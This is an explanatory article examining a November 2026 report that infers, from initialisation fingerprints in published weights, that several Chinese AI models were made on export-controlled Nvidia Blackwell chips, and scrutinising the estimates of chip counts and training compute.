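# The estimate that five Chinese AI models needed about 12,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips

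## The November 2026 report and where the figure of 12,000 comes from

The figure of about 12,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips is an estimate of how many four Chinese companies needed to train five AI models, all from 2026. Blackwell is a generation of AI processors that nobody may export to China without a US licence. The estimate comes from Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, which the researcher Will DePue published on 12 November 2026. DePue searched models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group for traces of the hardware used to make them, and found signs of Blackwell in six. US officials and journalists had already alleged that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI were using Blackwell chips, but had published no technical evidence.

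The number of chips the companies needed was a side question, which DePue addresses in the last of six main findings. Two sets of figures are now circulating. One gives roughly 500 to 3,000 chips for each training run, with no total. The other gives about 12,000 for all five runs, which is more than the sum of the per-run figures.

### Who made the estimate

DePue used to do research at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and now leads Unemployment Labs. The news site TechCrunch describes the group as a nonprofit, according to Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*. *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*, in Tom's Hardware, calls it "an independent research outfit". The earlier projects on DePue's web page have little to do with export controls. They include a working computer inside the design program Figma and a free collection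 of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that software uses to compare the meaning of texts.

DePue used only files that the four companies had published, with no evidence from inside the companies, and put checking code and samples of the data on the software-sharing site GitHub so that others could repeat some of the tests. When Antipov (2026) described the work in *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать* on 16 November for the Russian security-news site SecurityLab, nobody had yet independently confirmed all of the findings.

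### Training runs, Hopper and Blackwell

A large language model consists mostly of weights, which are billions of numbers that determine how it turns one piece of text into the next. The developer of an open-weight model publishes those numbers for anyone to download. Before training starts, software fills the weights with random values, which is called initialisation. During the training run, the model processes a huge quantity of text, measured in tokens (words or parts of words), and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve the model's predictions. Developers usually follow this long first stage with a shorter one, post-training, which starts from the trained weights and adapts the model to users' tasks.

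All of this requires an enormous number of multiplications and additions, most of which can be done in parallel. Developers therefore spread a run over hundreds or thousands of accelerators, which are processors built for parallel arithmetic. "Accelerator", "GPU" and "chip" all mean one such processor here.

Nvidia's Hopper generation includes the H100, H200 and H800. The next generation, Blackwell, includes the B200 and B300, as well as the GB200 and GB300, which combine Blackwell GPUs with a central processor designed by Nvidia. DePue's method relies on differences in the number of processor cores, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors. The three Hopper chips have 132, the B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152. The number of cores affects where the random starting values land in the weights, and DePue looked for this trace.

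All four Blackwell types are restricted chips, meaning that they need a US licence for export to China. Unemployment Labs knew of no report that Washington had granted one for any of them. In practice the requirement works as a ban, and China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) describes it as one, saying that Washington bars exports of Blackwell and the newer Rubin chips on the ground that advanced AI can have military uses. Owen, again following TechCrunch, adds that the ban extends to Chinese-owned firms. In 2026 the United States loosened its restrictions on the H200, a chip from the Hopper generation, in return for a 25% share of sales, but China Money Network notes that the attached conditions have complicated approvals.

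US policy has tightened again since DePue's report came out. On 25 November, Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) wrote in *Jensen Huang is back* that new US rules would curb Chinese access to advanced chips and overseas data centres. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) also write that the government has begun to escalate, and they expect more legislation. The five models were already public by then, so the older rules applied when their developers obtained computing power.

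### The six models

DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax are AI developers. Ant Group is the payments company behind Alipay and publishes its models under the name Ling. Unemployment Labs found that each of the four companies had an earlier model that matched Hopper and at least one later model that matched Blackwell.

| Company | Model | Released | Chip class that matches | Last earlier model listed as Hopper |
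|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | B200 or B300 | DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M3 | June 2026 | B200 or B300 | MiniMax-M2.7 (April 2026) |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.1-flash | October 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) |
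| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1-Pro | November 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) |

The match identifies only a class of chip. A B200 leaves the same trace as a B300, and an H800 leaves the same trace as an H100 SXM (the server version of the H100) or an H200. When the report names the H800 for an older model, it relies on the developer's disclosure.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code, which the company posted six weeks before Kimi K3, is built on weights from the Hopper period, but a small part of it matches the B200 or B300. DePue does not count it among the six. Not every Chinese developer moved to Blackwell. The newest readable models from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all matched Hopper, and DePue found no Nvidia trace in the weights of Meituan's LongCat-2.0, which the company says it trained on specialised AI chips.

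DePue estimated chip numbers for the training runs of five of the six models, leaving out Kimi K3.1-Pro. That model has the same seed as Kimi K3. A seed is the number from which a random-number generator derives its output. With the same seed and chip layout, the software fills the weights with the same values every time. DePue suggests that K3.1-Pro "may be a checkpoint of K3 with further post-training", meaning a saved copy of K3 that Moonshot kept training. If so, an estimate for K3.1-Pro would count K3's long training run twice.

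That seems a sensible reason to leave K3.1-Pro out, but the "may be" is warranted. Engineers can use one seed for several models, so a shared seed does not prove shared training. If Moonshot did train K3.1-Pro from scratch, the estimate omits a sixth training run, perhaps about as large as the one for K3.

### Two sets of figures

In the sixth finding, Unemployment Labs estimates that each run used between 500 and 3,000 Blackwell chips for two or three months. A table gives a best estimate and a much wider range for each model. The calculation divides the number of operations a run required by the number one chip can perform in that time, and it assumes that each company trained its model on the same hardware that initialised it. Neither the finding nor the table gives a total number of chips for the five runs. The only total given is the cost of the five clusters, which would be more than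 half a billion dollars at about $70,000 per chip.

Antipov's article of 16 November gives the total of about 12,000 chips, with a range of 7,000 to 22,000. It also gives figures for two of the five models, about 4,500 chips for Kimi K3 and about 3,000 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Training run | Unemployment Labs: best estimate | Unemployment Labs: range | Antipov |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,000–1,500 | 250–4,500 | no figure |
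| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2,000–2,500 | 750–6,000 | about 3,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,000–3,000 | 1,000–8,000 | about 4,500 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 500–600 | 200–2,000 | no figure |
| Ling-3.1-flash | 1,100–1,650 | 400–6,500 | no figure |
| All five | no total | no total | about 12,000 (7,000–22,000) |

Both of Antipov's figures for single models lie inside the ranges in the per-run table, so the two sets do not directly contradict each other, but their central estimates differ. The SecurityLab figure for Kimi K3 is 50% above the top of the earlier best estimate. Rounding cannot explain the gap in the total either, since the best estimates in the per-run table add up to between 6,600 and 9,250. If Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro account for 7,500 of the 12,000, about 4,500 remain for the other three models, to which the per-run table assigns at most 3,750. Someone appears to have redone the calculation with different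 inputs.

Antipov is unlikely to have got the numbers wrong. The same article includes details that suggest a close reading of DePue's work, such as the result that an ordinary run of the software on a B300 reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of starting values in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It also links to the report and to the code on GitHub. Antipov could still have got one figure wrong, but probably not two components, a total and a range that fit together.

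A more plausible explanation is that DePue revised the estimate within days of publishing it. The lower numbers spread first. On 13 November Emergent, a company that sells AI tools for building software, published *Six Chinese AI Models Show Blackwell GPU Fingerprints*, which repeats the range of 500 to 3,000 chips per run and does not mention 12,000. A day later Owen consulted the report and cited it under a shorter title, *Chinese frontier AI models carry the fingerprint of export-controlled GPUs*. Owen also noted that the report was openly "not confident" in its estimates of size. Antipov's article includes this warning, but Emergent's post omits it when discussing the scale of the runs.

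On the report's web page, the description attached to the preview image refers to ten models, but the table it describes has eleven rows. This shows only that someone changed the table at some point, possibly before publication.

None of this proves that the chip numbers were revised. Owen may have shortened the title, and the page's list of contents has no entry for changes or corrections. Both sets of numbers may also have been in the report from the start, one among the main findings and the other further down under different assumptions, though it would be odd for one document to estimate 2,000 to 3,000 chips for Kimi K3 in one place and 4,500 in another.

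Antipov writes that the hardware could cost more than half a billion dollars, the same sum given in the version with the lower numbers. But at $70,000 per chip, 12,000 chips would cost $840 million, and "more than half a billion" is an accurate but strange way to describe that amount. Perhaps DePue lowered the assumed price when raising the number of chips, or changed the number and left the cost sentence unchanged. The origin of the 12,000 remains unsettled, and anyone who cites the figure is relying on Antipov's account of the report.

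On that account, 12,000 is a central estimate within a range of 7,000 to 22,000. Writing that the five runs needed "up to 12,000" chips presents the middle of the range as its maximum and leaves out the lower end. The ratios support reading 12,000 as a central estimate, since it is about 1.7 times the lower bound and the upper bound is about 1.8 times 12,000. When an estimate comes from multiplying and dividing several uncertain quantities, the best guess tends to be near the middle of the range in proportional terms, with the range extending further above it than below in absolute terms.

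Antipov reports that DePue considers the estimates of both chips and cost unreliable. The number of chips depends on how long each run lasted, how efficiently the company used its hardware and how much text the model processed, and the companies have not disclosed enough to determine these. Antipov therefore treats the 12,000 as a supposition, not a count of chips that anyone bought or rented.

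## What the hardware fingerprint proves about training

Both sets of chip numbers rest on an assumption, which Unemployment Labs states, that each company trained its model on the kind of chip that generated the model's starting values. DePue's evidence that hardware with Blackwell's layout generated those values is very strong, but it bears directly only on the starting values. The evidence that the companies then trained the models on Blackwell chips is weaker and mostly indirect.

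### How the thread count gets into the weights

PyTorch, the software library behind most large AI models, takes starting values from a random-number generator called Philox. Philox calculates each random-looking number from a seed and the number's position in a sequence.

A model has billions of weights, so the chip divides the work among threads, which are streams of instructions that run side by side. Each thread has its own sequence of numbers. The first thread fills the first place in a block of weights, the second fills the second, and so on. Once every thread has filled one place, the first thread fills the next free place and the cycle repeats.

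Suppose one chip runs four threads, A to D, and another runs five, A to E. Both use the same seed, so A1, the first number from thread A, is the same on both chips.

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | D1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | D2 | A3 | B3 |
| Five threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | D1 | E1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | D2 | E2 |

The two chips have the same numbers in the first four places and different numbers in every place after that, though most of the numbers appear on both. Owen cites a larger example from DePue, with 48 and 40 threads, in which only 6% of the values are in the same place.

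On a real chip, the number of threads depends on the number of streaming multiprocessors (SMs). For a large enough block of weights, PyTorch uses 2,048 threads per SM.

| Chip class | SMs | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM, H200, H800 (Hopper) | 132 | 270,336 |
| B200, B300 (Blackwell) | 148 | 303,104 |
| GB200, GB300 (Blackwell) | 152 | 311,296 |

The first 270,336 places therefore come out the same on all three classes of chip, so a smaller block carries no fingerprint. In a block of 500 million weights, each thread fills about 1,850 places on a Hopper chip and about 1,650 on a B200, and almost no values land in the same place on both.

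Training then changes most of these values, but two kinds of trace survive. A model's vocabulary usually has some entries that never occur in the training text, and training barely changes their weights. The other weights keep what DePue calls a "weak but measurable relationship" to their starting values. A weak relationship is detectable when there are many weights to compare, because the correlation between two unrelated lists of *n* numbers typically differs from zero by only about 1/√*n*. For 25 million weights, that is 0.0002, so a correlation of 0.01 is 50 times what chance would typically produce.

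Separate research supports the idea that initialisation leaves a lasting mark. *SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that untrained language models already have slight biases in their predictions, which depend on the seed and stay detectable throughout training. It tested models built like Meta's LLaMA and Alibaba's Qwen. The work has no bearing on chip types, but it makes it less surprising that DePue could recover a seed from a finished model.

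### How reliably DePue can read the chip class

DePue did not know the seeds in advance, so the search covered about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout to find the one that best reproduced the surviving values. With so many attempts, some unrelated combination is bound to match well by chance. Unemployment Labs expects the best chance match to reach about 8 sigma, where one sigma is the typical size of random variation. This figure is slightly cautious, since the standard formula gives about 7.4 for 6 trillion independent attempts.

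The best matches that Unemployment Labs found for the six models range from 49 to 1,385 sigma, far above 8 sigma, and the weakest single test in the report reaches 20. If the statistical model is right, chance cannot explain these results. The main concern is then a mistake in the test, such as treating related values as independent, which a higher sigma does not rule out. DePue guarded against one common mistake by checking each winning combination, without further adjustment, on weights that were not used in the search.

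The tests on physical chips are easier to interpret. The B300 run reproduced 461 of 469 rows of starting values from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where a row is presumably the list of weights for one vocabulary entry. Antipov reports that all 461 had a correlation above 0.99 with the published rows and that 445 were identical in every bit. An H100 failed to reproduce them. For Kimi K3, a GB200 reproduced all 13 rows that had survived training. The 445 exact matches would be hard to explain unless DePue had found the right seed and thread count.

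DePue ran no such test on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiniMax-M3 or Ling-3.1-flash. For these three of the five runs in the chip estimate, the reading depends on the statistical match and on the method's record in other cases.

DePue applied the method to 24 models whose developers had said what hardware they used, and its result matched the developer's account every time. With only 24 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 12%, at 95% confidence. The lack of an Nvidia trace in LongCat-2.0 also fits Meituan's account of its hardware.

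No replication or technical rebuttal appears to have come out by early December, but after only three weeks this is weak evidence for the method. Searching 6 trillion combinations takes a lot of computation, but once DePue has named a seed, anyone who can rent a B300 can easily check whether it gives the right rows for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

### The AMD alternative

A thread count of 303,104 or 311,296 could also come from a rival to Nvidia's chips, AMD's MI300X, which is likewise subject to US export restrictions on China. The MI300X has 304 cores, and an operator can configure it to use only 148 or 152 of them. DePue confirmed that an MI300X set up this way produces the same layouts as Blackwell.

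DePue ruled this out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash with a finer test. Nvidia and AMD chips perform one of the calculations slightly differently, so some starting values differ slightly. According to Owen, DePue examined 377 values where the two makers' results differ. The published weights matched Nvidia's result in 363 cases and AMD's in none. The other 14 matched neither, perhaps because training had altered them slightly.

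The same test could not settle the question for the other five models. The GB200 test on Kimi K3 doesn't settle it either, because it shows that a GB200 can produce the 13 rows but not that an MI300X cannot. DePue considers AMD very unlikely for all five, because a company would have had to set up a whole cluster in an unusual way. This is convincing for a training cluster, since a company short of computing power would not leave half of each chip idle. But the argument assumes that the companies initialised their models on the training cluster. It is weaker if a single AMD machine only generated the starting values, although there is no obvious reason to configure one machine that way either.

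If the developers trained some of these models on AMD chips, they still used restricted hardware, but the estimate for those models divides by the speed of the wrong processor.

### From starting values to training

DePue's wording is inconsistent on this point. The heading of the first main finding says that six models "read as Blackwell-trained", while the summary says that the fingerprint supports that inference "without proving" it. News coverage has mostly adopted the stronger version. Tom's Hardware's headline said "trained using banned Nvidia Blackwell GPUs", and Owen points out that TechCrunch also wrote of training where the report claims only initialisation. *Забороненічіпи Nvidia стоять за найпотужнішими моделями штучного інтелекту в Китаї* (Сизов, 2026), apparently a Ukrainian version of the TechCrunch article, does add that the models were not necessarily trained entirely on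 Nvidia chips.

A company could have left this fingerprint with a single B300 rented for an afternoon. Generating random values for even a trillion weights takes minutes, and one chip can do it piece by piece. The fingerprint alone therefore doesn't show whether a company used one B300 or thousands.

Few developers would have reason to initialise a model on one class of chip and train it on another. A training program normally creates the starting values when it launches, on the chips that will hold the weights. The 24 models with known hardware offer some support for this. Developers who disclose their hardware usually name the chips they trained on, while DePue's method detects the chips they initialised on. If developers often used different classes for the two steps, some of the 24 comparisons should have failed.

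The strength of this support depends on how many of those developers had more than one type of chip to choose from. A company that owned only Hopper chips would pass the test automatically. One of the most relevant cases is Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra, which matches 152 SMs. Unemployment Labs counts this as a success because Nvidia's technical report names the GB200 for one phase of the training. The match confirms that the method identified a chip that Nvidia used, but it does not show that Nvidia used the GB200 for all of the training.

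DeepSeek's two models, V4-Flash and V4-Pro, came out in the same month but match different classes of Blackwell chip. If DeepSeek had generated the starting values for both on one machine and copied them to where each model was trained, both would probably show the same layout. The difference makes more sense if each run began on its own cluster.

Kimi K3's fingerprint is also consistent with an earlier allegation. Saleem (2026), in *Moonshot Owns Secret NVIDIA GB300 Servers and Tapped Thailand's GB300 Stash*, reported on 22 July that a Trump administration official had accused Moonshot of training K3 on GB300 chips, some its own and some in Thailand. Moonshot published K3's weights only on 27 July, according to 吕 (2026), in *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计*, an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, so the official cannot have got the idea from the weights. Almost four months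 later, DePue found the layout that a GB300 would leave, though the search could just as well have pointed to Hopper or the B200. The official gave no public evidence and may be wrong about the details, but the allegation was about training and named the right class of chip.

Ferreira (2026), in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, reports a looser version of the US government's claim, in which Moonshot bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds "to help it train models". That wording would also fit if Blackwell chips were used for only part of the training.

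The outside evidence on DeepSeek is less specific. In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek had built its new model with thousands of chips that smugglers had taken apart abroad and brought into China. According to China Money Network's account of the story, DeepSeek did not respond at the time, and Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such smuggling and that it "seems far-fetched". If the story is true, the new model was presumably V4, which came out four months later.

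MiniMax-M3 and Ling-3.1-flash have no comparable outside support. In the per-run set of estimates they make up about a quarter of the chips.

### Kimi K2.7-Code

Kimi K2.7-Code, which is not in the estimate, fits the assumption least well. It has Hopper-era weights and one small part that matches the B200 or B300. Moonshot probably added or replaced a component in an existing model, then trained the result further.

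The fingerprint in each part of a model dates from when that part was created, and nothing that happens later changes it. Someone who saw only the small part of K2.7-Code and applied the formula for a full training run would attribute to Blackwell chips computation that Hopper chips had done months earlier. The rest of the model, seen alone, would suggest that Moonshot was still working on Hopper, even if the company did all the later training on Blackwell. Antipov similarly argues that the absence of a trace in the other models DePue examined does not establish what hardware the developers used afterwards. The Hopper readings for Alibaba, Zhipu and the others have the same weakness.

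Kimi K3, one of the five models in the estimate, is unlikely to be an old model with a few new parts, as K2.7-Code is. 吕 describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters and a new attention mechanism, the component that relates the words of a text to one another, so Moonshot could not simply have reused K2's weights.

Ling-3.1-flash is a more plausible candidate. It came out two months after Ling-3.0-flash, which matches Hopper, and the version number suggests a modest update. If Ant Group started from the older model and only added parts on GB200 or GB300 chips, the estimate of 1,100 to 1,650 chips for a complete run is far too high. But DePue noticed the mixture in K2.7-Code, and the same search would probably have found Hopper traces in Ling-3.1-flash if it had inherited most of its weights. Other researchers can check this because the weights are public.

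### Why a company might change chips

The most likely reason is supply. Training runs last months, and a saved model can move to different hardware with some engineering work. A company might start on rented Blackwell chips and lose them when the contract ends or the supplier becomes worried about US rules. It might also add older chips to the cluster to finish sooner. All four companies, except possibly DeepSeek, used Hopper shortly before or while they adopted Blackwell. DeepSeek's last Hopper reading is from 2024. MiniMax's last model to match Hopper came out two months before M3. If M3's run took two to three months, as the estimate assumes, MiniMax was probably already training M3 when it released the older model.

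Moonshot works with more than one kind of processor. 吕 writes that the company tested K3 on Nvidia's H200 and on chips from another supplier, though these tests do not show which chips Moonshot used for training.

Engineers tune their code to the memory, number formats and network of a particular system, so they have to redo part of that work when they change chips. In a cluster that mixes fast and slow chips, the fast ones often have to wait. A company would therefore have a good reason to keep a long run in one place if it could. Moving between two sites with the same type of chip is easier and would not contradict the assumption. If the US official was right about K3, Moonshot's own servers and those in Thailand both contained GB300s.

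Deliberate concealment would mostly make Blackwell-trained models look Hopper-trained. A company that wanted to hide its Blackwell chips would have generated the starting values on Hopper, and DePue would have listed its model as Hopper. Before 12 November a company had nothing to gain from making a Hopper-trained model look like a Blackwell one. Concealment is more likely now that the method is public, because defeating it takes only a few minutes on another chip.

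Kimi K3 and the two DeepSeek models were probably trained mostly on Blackwell chips. This is somewhat less certain for MiniMax-M3 and Ling-3.1-flash. The assumption is less likely to hold for all five models than for any one of them. Even if developers switched chip class in only one run out of twenty, the chance that at least one of five runs involved a switch would be about 23%.

### What partial use would do to the chip count

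The effect on the estimate depends on when the other chips did their share of the computation. In the per-run set, the best estimate for Kimi K3 is 2,000 to 3,000 chips for two to three months. At 2,000 chips for three months, the run would take 6,000 chip-months, where one chip-month is one chip working for one month. Suppose that Blackwell chips did only half of that computation.

| Blackwell's part in the K3 run | Blackwell chip-months | Blackwell chips |
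|---|---|---|
| All of the computation, over three months | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| Half, alongside other chips for all three months | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Half, in the first month, before a move to other chips | 3,000 | 3,000 |

Blackwell use falls by half in both mixed cases, but the number of Blackwell chips falls only if the two types ran side by side. If Moonshot did half the work in a single month and then moved the run elsewhere, it needed more Blackwell chips than originally estimated, for a shorter time.

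The published ranges do not include this uncertainty, because Unemployment Labs assumed in its per-run figures that each company used only one kind of hardware. The total of 12,000 that Antipov reports and its range presumably leave it out too. If other chips were used alongside Blackwell throughout and did a little over 40% of the computation in every run, the central figure would drop below 7,000, the bottom of that range.

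An error about a single run would change the estimate more for some models than for others. If Moonshot used Blackwell only to initialise Kimi K3, Antipov's estimate of 12,000 chips would fall by about 4,500. The same mistake about MiniMax-M3 would remove only 500 to 600 chips from the per-run set, or about 7% of that set's sum. The outside evidence for training on Blackwell is strongest for K3, the largest of the five runs, which limits how far such errors are likely to throw off the total.

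## How much computation the five training runs needed

The number of chips a training run needs depends first on how much arithmetic it involves. Unemployment Labs estimates this training compute with a widely used rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The result is a number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each one addition or one multiplication. "Parameter" here means "weight", and a model's active parameters are the ones it uses to process any single token.

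DeepSeek has published the sizes of its two models and the amount of text each trained on. Moonshot AI has published the size of Kimi K3 but not the amount of training text, and even less information is available for MiniMax-M3 and Ling-3.1-flash. These three models account for about 55% of the chips in the per-run set of estimates, and that share depends partly on guesses about training data.

### Where the 6 comes from

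A language model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights and adds up the products, so each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token. This process, called a forward pass, ends with a prediction of the next token.

The software then compares the prediction with the real next token and works backwards through the layers to find out how each weight contributed to the error. Working backwards takes twice as much arithmetic as making the prediction, because the software has to calculate two results at every weight. It uses one to adjust the weight and the other to repeat the calculation in the previous layer.

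Suppose a weight of 0.5 receives the number 3, and the error would grow by 0.2 for each unit added to the layer's output.

| Step | Multiplication | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 | Add 1.5 to the layer's output |
| Backward, to adjust the weight | 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 | Add 0.6 to the weight's total for the batch |
| Backward, for the previous layer | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | Add 0.1 to the signal for that layer |

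That makes six operations for one weight and one token. Adjusting the weights adds little computation because the software does it only once per batch, and a batch for DeepSeek-V4-Pro contained as many as 94.4 million tokens.

### Why only active parameters count

All of the models here whose design is public are mixtures of experts. Each layer of such a model has many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small component called a router chooses a few of them for each token. A layer of DeepSeek-V4-Pro has one expert that every token uses and 384 others, from which six are chosen for each token. The remaining 378 do no arithmetic for that token in either the forward or the backward pass.

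V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters in total but uses only 49 billion for each token, or about 3%. Using the total in the formula would give a result 33 times too high. The total still matters for memory, since the cluster has to store every expert.

### The two DeepSeek runs

DeepSeek gives the sizes and token counts of both models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its technical report, and Nvidia lists the same numbers of parameters. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, so the calculation is:

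49 billion × 33 trillion = 1.617 × 10²⁴

1.617 × 10²⁴ × 6 ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters and trained on 32 trillion tokens, which gives 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Rounding in the published inputs could change either result by a few percent at most.

For the other three models, the compute in the table below is only as good as the inferences behind it.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Source of the inputs |
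|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | All disclosed |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | All disclosed |
| Kimi K3 | 2.78 trillion | 104.2 billion | 15.5–33 trillion | 0.97–2.1 × 10²⁵ | Size disclosed, tokens inferred from other models |
| MiniMax-M3 | 428 billion | At most about 23 billion | About 29 trillion | At most about 4.0 × 10²⁴ | Total from a third party, the rest inferred |
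| Ling-3.1-flash | No figure | No figure | No figure | About 5–7 × 10²⁴ | Inferred from the chip estimate |

### Kimi K3's missing token count

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) gives K3's size in round numbers, and *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* puts it at 2.78 trillion parameters, with 104.2 billion active. According to *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, Moonshot did not disclose how many tokens it trained K3 on, how many chips it used, what type they were or how many hours they ran. DePue therefore had to infer the token count.

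The chip numbers give a rough idea of what DePue assumed. The per-run estimate for K3 fits a run of about 6,000 chip-months. At the 35% utilisation that Unemployment Labs assumes and a peak speed of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, that is about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Dividing by 6 × 104.2 billion gives about 20 trillion tokens.

This is probably a little too high, because the same backward calculation for V4-Pro gives 1.0 to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, somewhat more than the 9.7 × 10²⁴ that follows from DeepSeek's own numbers. Comparing the two models avoids this problem. The best estimate of K3's chips is 1 to 1.2 times that of V4-Pro's. If the same ratio holds for compute, K3 trained on 15.5 to 18.6 trillion tokens. The lower figure equals the token count that the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports for that earlier Moonshot model. DePue may have started from K2's token count, though the match could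 be a coincidence.

Antipov's figures give K3 1.5 times as many chips as V4-Pro, which would correspond to a higher count of about 23 trillion tokens for K3. DeepSeek disclosed V4-Pro's token count, so a new guess about training data cannot explain why V4-Pro's estimate is higher in Antipov's article than in the earlier set. Some other input must differ, such as the speed of the chips or the length of the run. But K3's estimate is about 80% above the middle of the earlier one, while V4-Pro's is only about a third higher. If DePue did revise the estimates, the revision probably included more training data for K3, or at least something that affected K3 more than V4-Pro.

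#### What other models suggest

Disclosed token counts for recent models of this kind differ by only about a factor of two. Kimi K2 was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, MiniMax's M2 on 29.2 trillion, and DeepSeek's two models on 32 and 33 trillion. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), which describes a much smaller model with K3's type of attention, lists about 18 trillion.

Before K3, Moonshot made Kimi K2.5 by taking K2's base model, already trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, and training it on another 15 trillion (SiliconANGLE, 2026), for a total of about 30 trillion. Some of the added text may have been repeated from the first training run. Still, Moonshot could easily have used 30 trillion tokens for K3 as well, which would then have needed about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice as much as V4-Pro. By this comparison, both of DePue's apparent assumptions, 15 to 20 trillion tokens in the per-run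 set and 23 trillion in Antipov's, look somewhat low but not unreasonable.

Plain token counts are probably a better guide to how much text a model was trained on than a fixed ratio of tokens to active parameters. The ratio varies widely among the disclosed cases. V4-Pro had about 670 tokens per active parameter, K2 about 480 and V4-Flash about 2,500. At K2's ratio, K3 would have needed 50 trillion tokens, far more than any of the models above. The supply of good text probably limits developers more than any fixed ratio does.

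Moonshot's efficiency claim does not help much in estimating K3's training compute either. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* repeats the company's figure that K3's "overall scaling efficiency" is about 2.5 times K2's, which describes how much quality Moonshot gets from a given amount of computation. Dividing K3's training compute by 2.5 would be a mistake, because the rule counts the operations the chips performed, however much the model learned from them. Moonshot could have used the gain to train on less text, or to build a better model with the same amount of text.

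#### What happens if the guess is wrong

Training compute is proportional to the number of tokens, so doubling the token count doubles the compute and the number of chips needed to finish the run in the same time.

| Tokens assumed for Kimi K3 | Training compute (FLOP) | Chips, scaled from the per-run best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1,000–1,500 |
| 20 trillion | 1.25 × 10²⁵ | 2,000–3,000 |
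| 40 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 4,000–6,000 |

In Antipov's set, the same change to K3 alone would raise the total from 12,000 chips to 16,500 or lower it to 9,750. Both totals are within the range of 7,000 to 22,000.

The published ranges for single models do not seem to allow much for this uncertainty. In the per-run set, the ranges for K3 and V4-Pro both span a factor of eight, even though DeepSeek disclosed everything the rule requires for V4-Pro. If DePue was equally unsure about the hardware in both cases, K3's range should be wider than V4-Pro's, so either K3's is too narrow or V4-Pro's is wider than necessary.

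### MiniMax-M3

SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview*, a public comparison of how fast chips run various models, lists MiniMax-M3 with 428 billion parameters. *K2-Horizon* (2026) presents a model with 23 billion active parameters and reports that every model it was compared with activates more, except M3. M3 therefore has at most about 23 billion active parameters.

MiniMax does not appear to have published a token count for M3, so the best available guide is the previous generation, M2. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that M2 has 229.9 billion total parameters, 9.8 billion of them active, and was trained on 29.2 trillion tokens, which works out to 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training M3 on the same number of tokens would take 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP if it has 23 billion active parameters, or 3.2 × 10²⁴ if it activates the same share of its weights as M2, about 18 billion parameters.

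The per-run estimate of 500 to 600 chips corresponds to less than this, about 2.4 to 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DePue may have assumed less text or fewer active parameters. The difference hardly changes the total, because even at 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP the best estimate for M3 would stay below 1,000 chips.

### Ling-3.1-flash

The estimate for Ling-3.1-flash is harder to make sense of. Both ends of DePue's best-estimate range for it, in chips, are exactly 55% of those for K3. Working backwards from the chip count, as for K3, gives 5 to 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, two to three times as much as V4-Flash. That is a lot for a model with "flash" in its name, since developers tend to use the word for the smaller and faster member of a family.

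If Ling-3.1-flash had the same 13 billion active parameters as V4-Flash, Ant Group would have needed to train it on roughly 70 to 85 trillion tokens, more than twice DeepSeek's count. If it was trained on 33 trillion tokens, it would need around 27 to 34 billion active parameters, which is more plausible. DePue had the published weights, which offer a good way to check the model's size but not how much text it was trained on.

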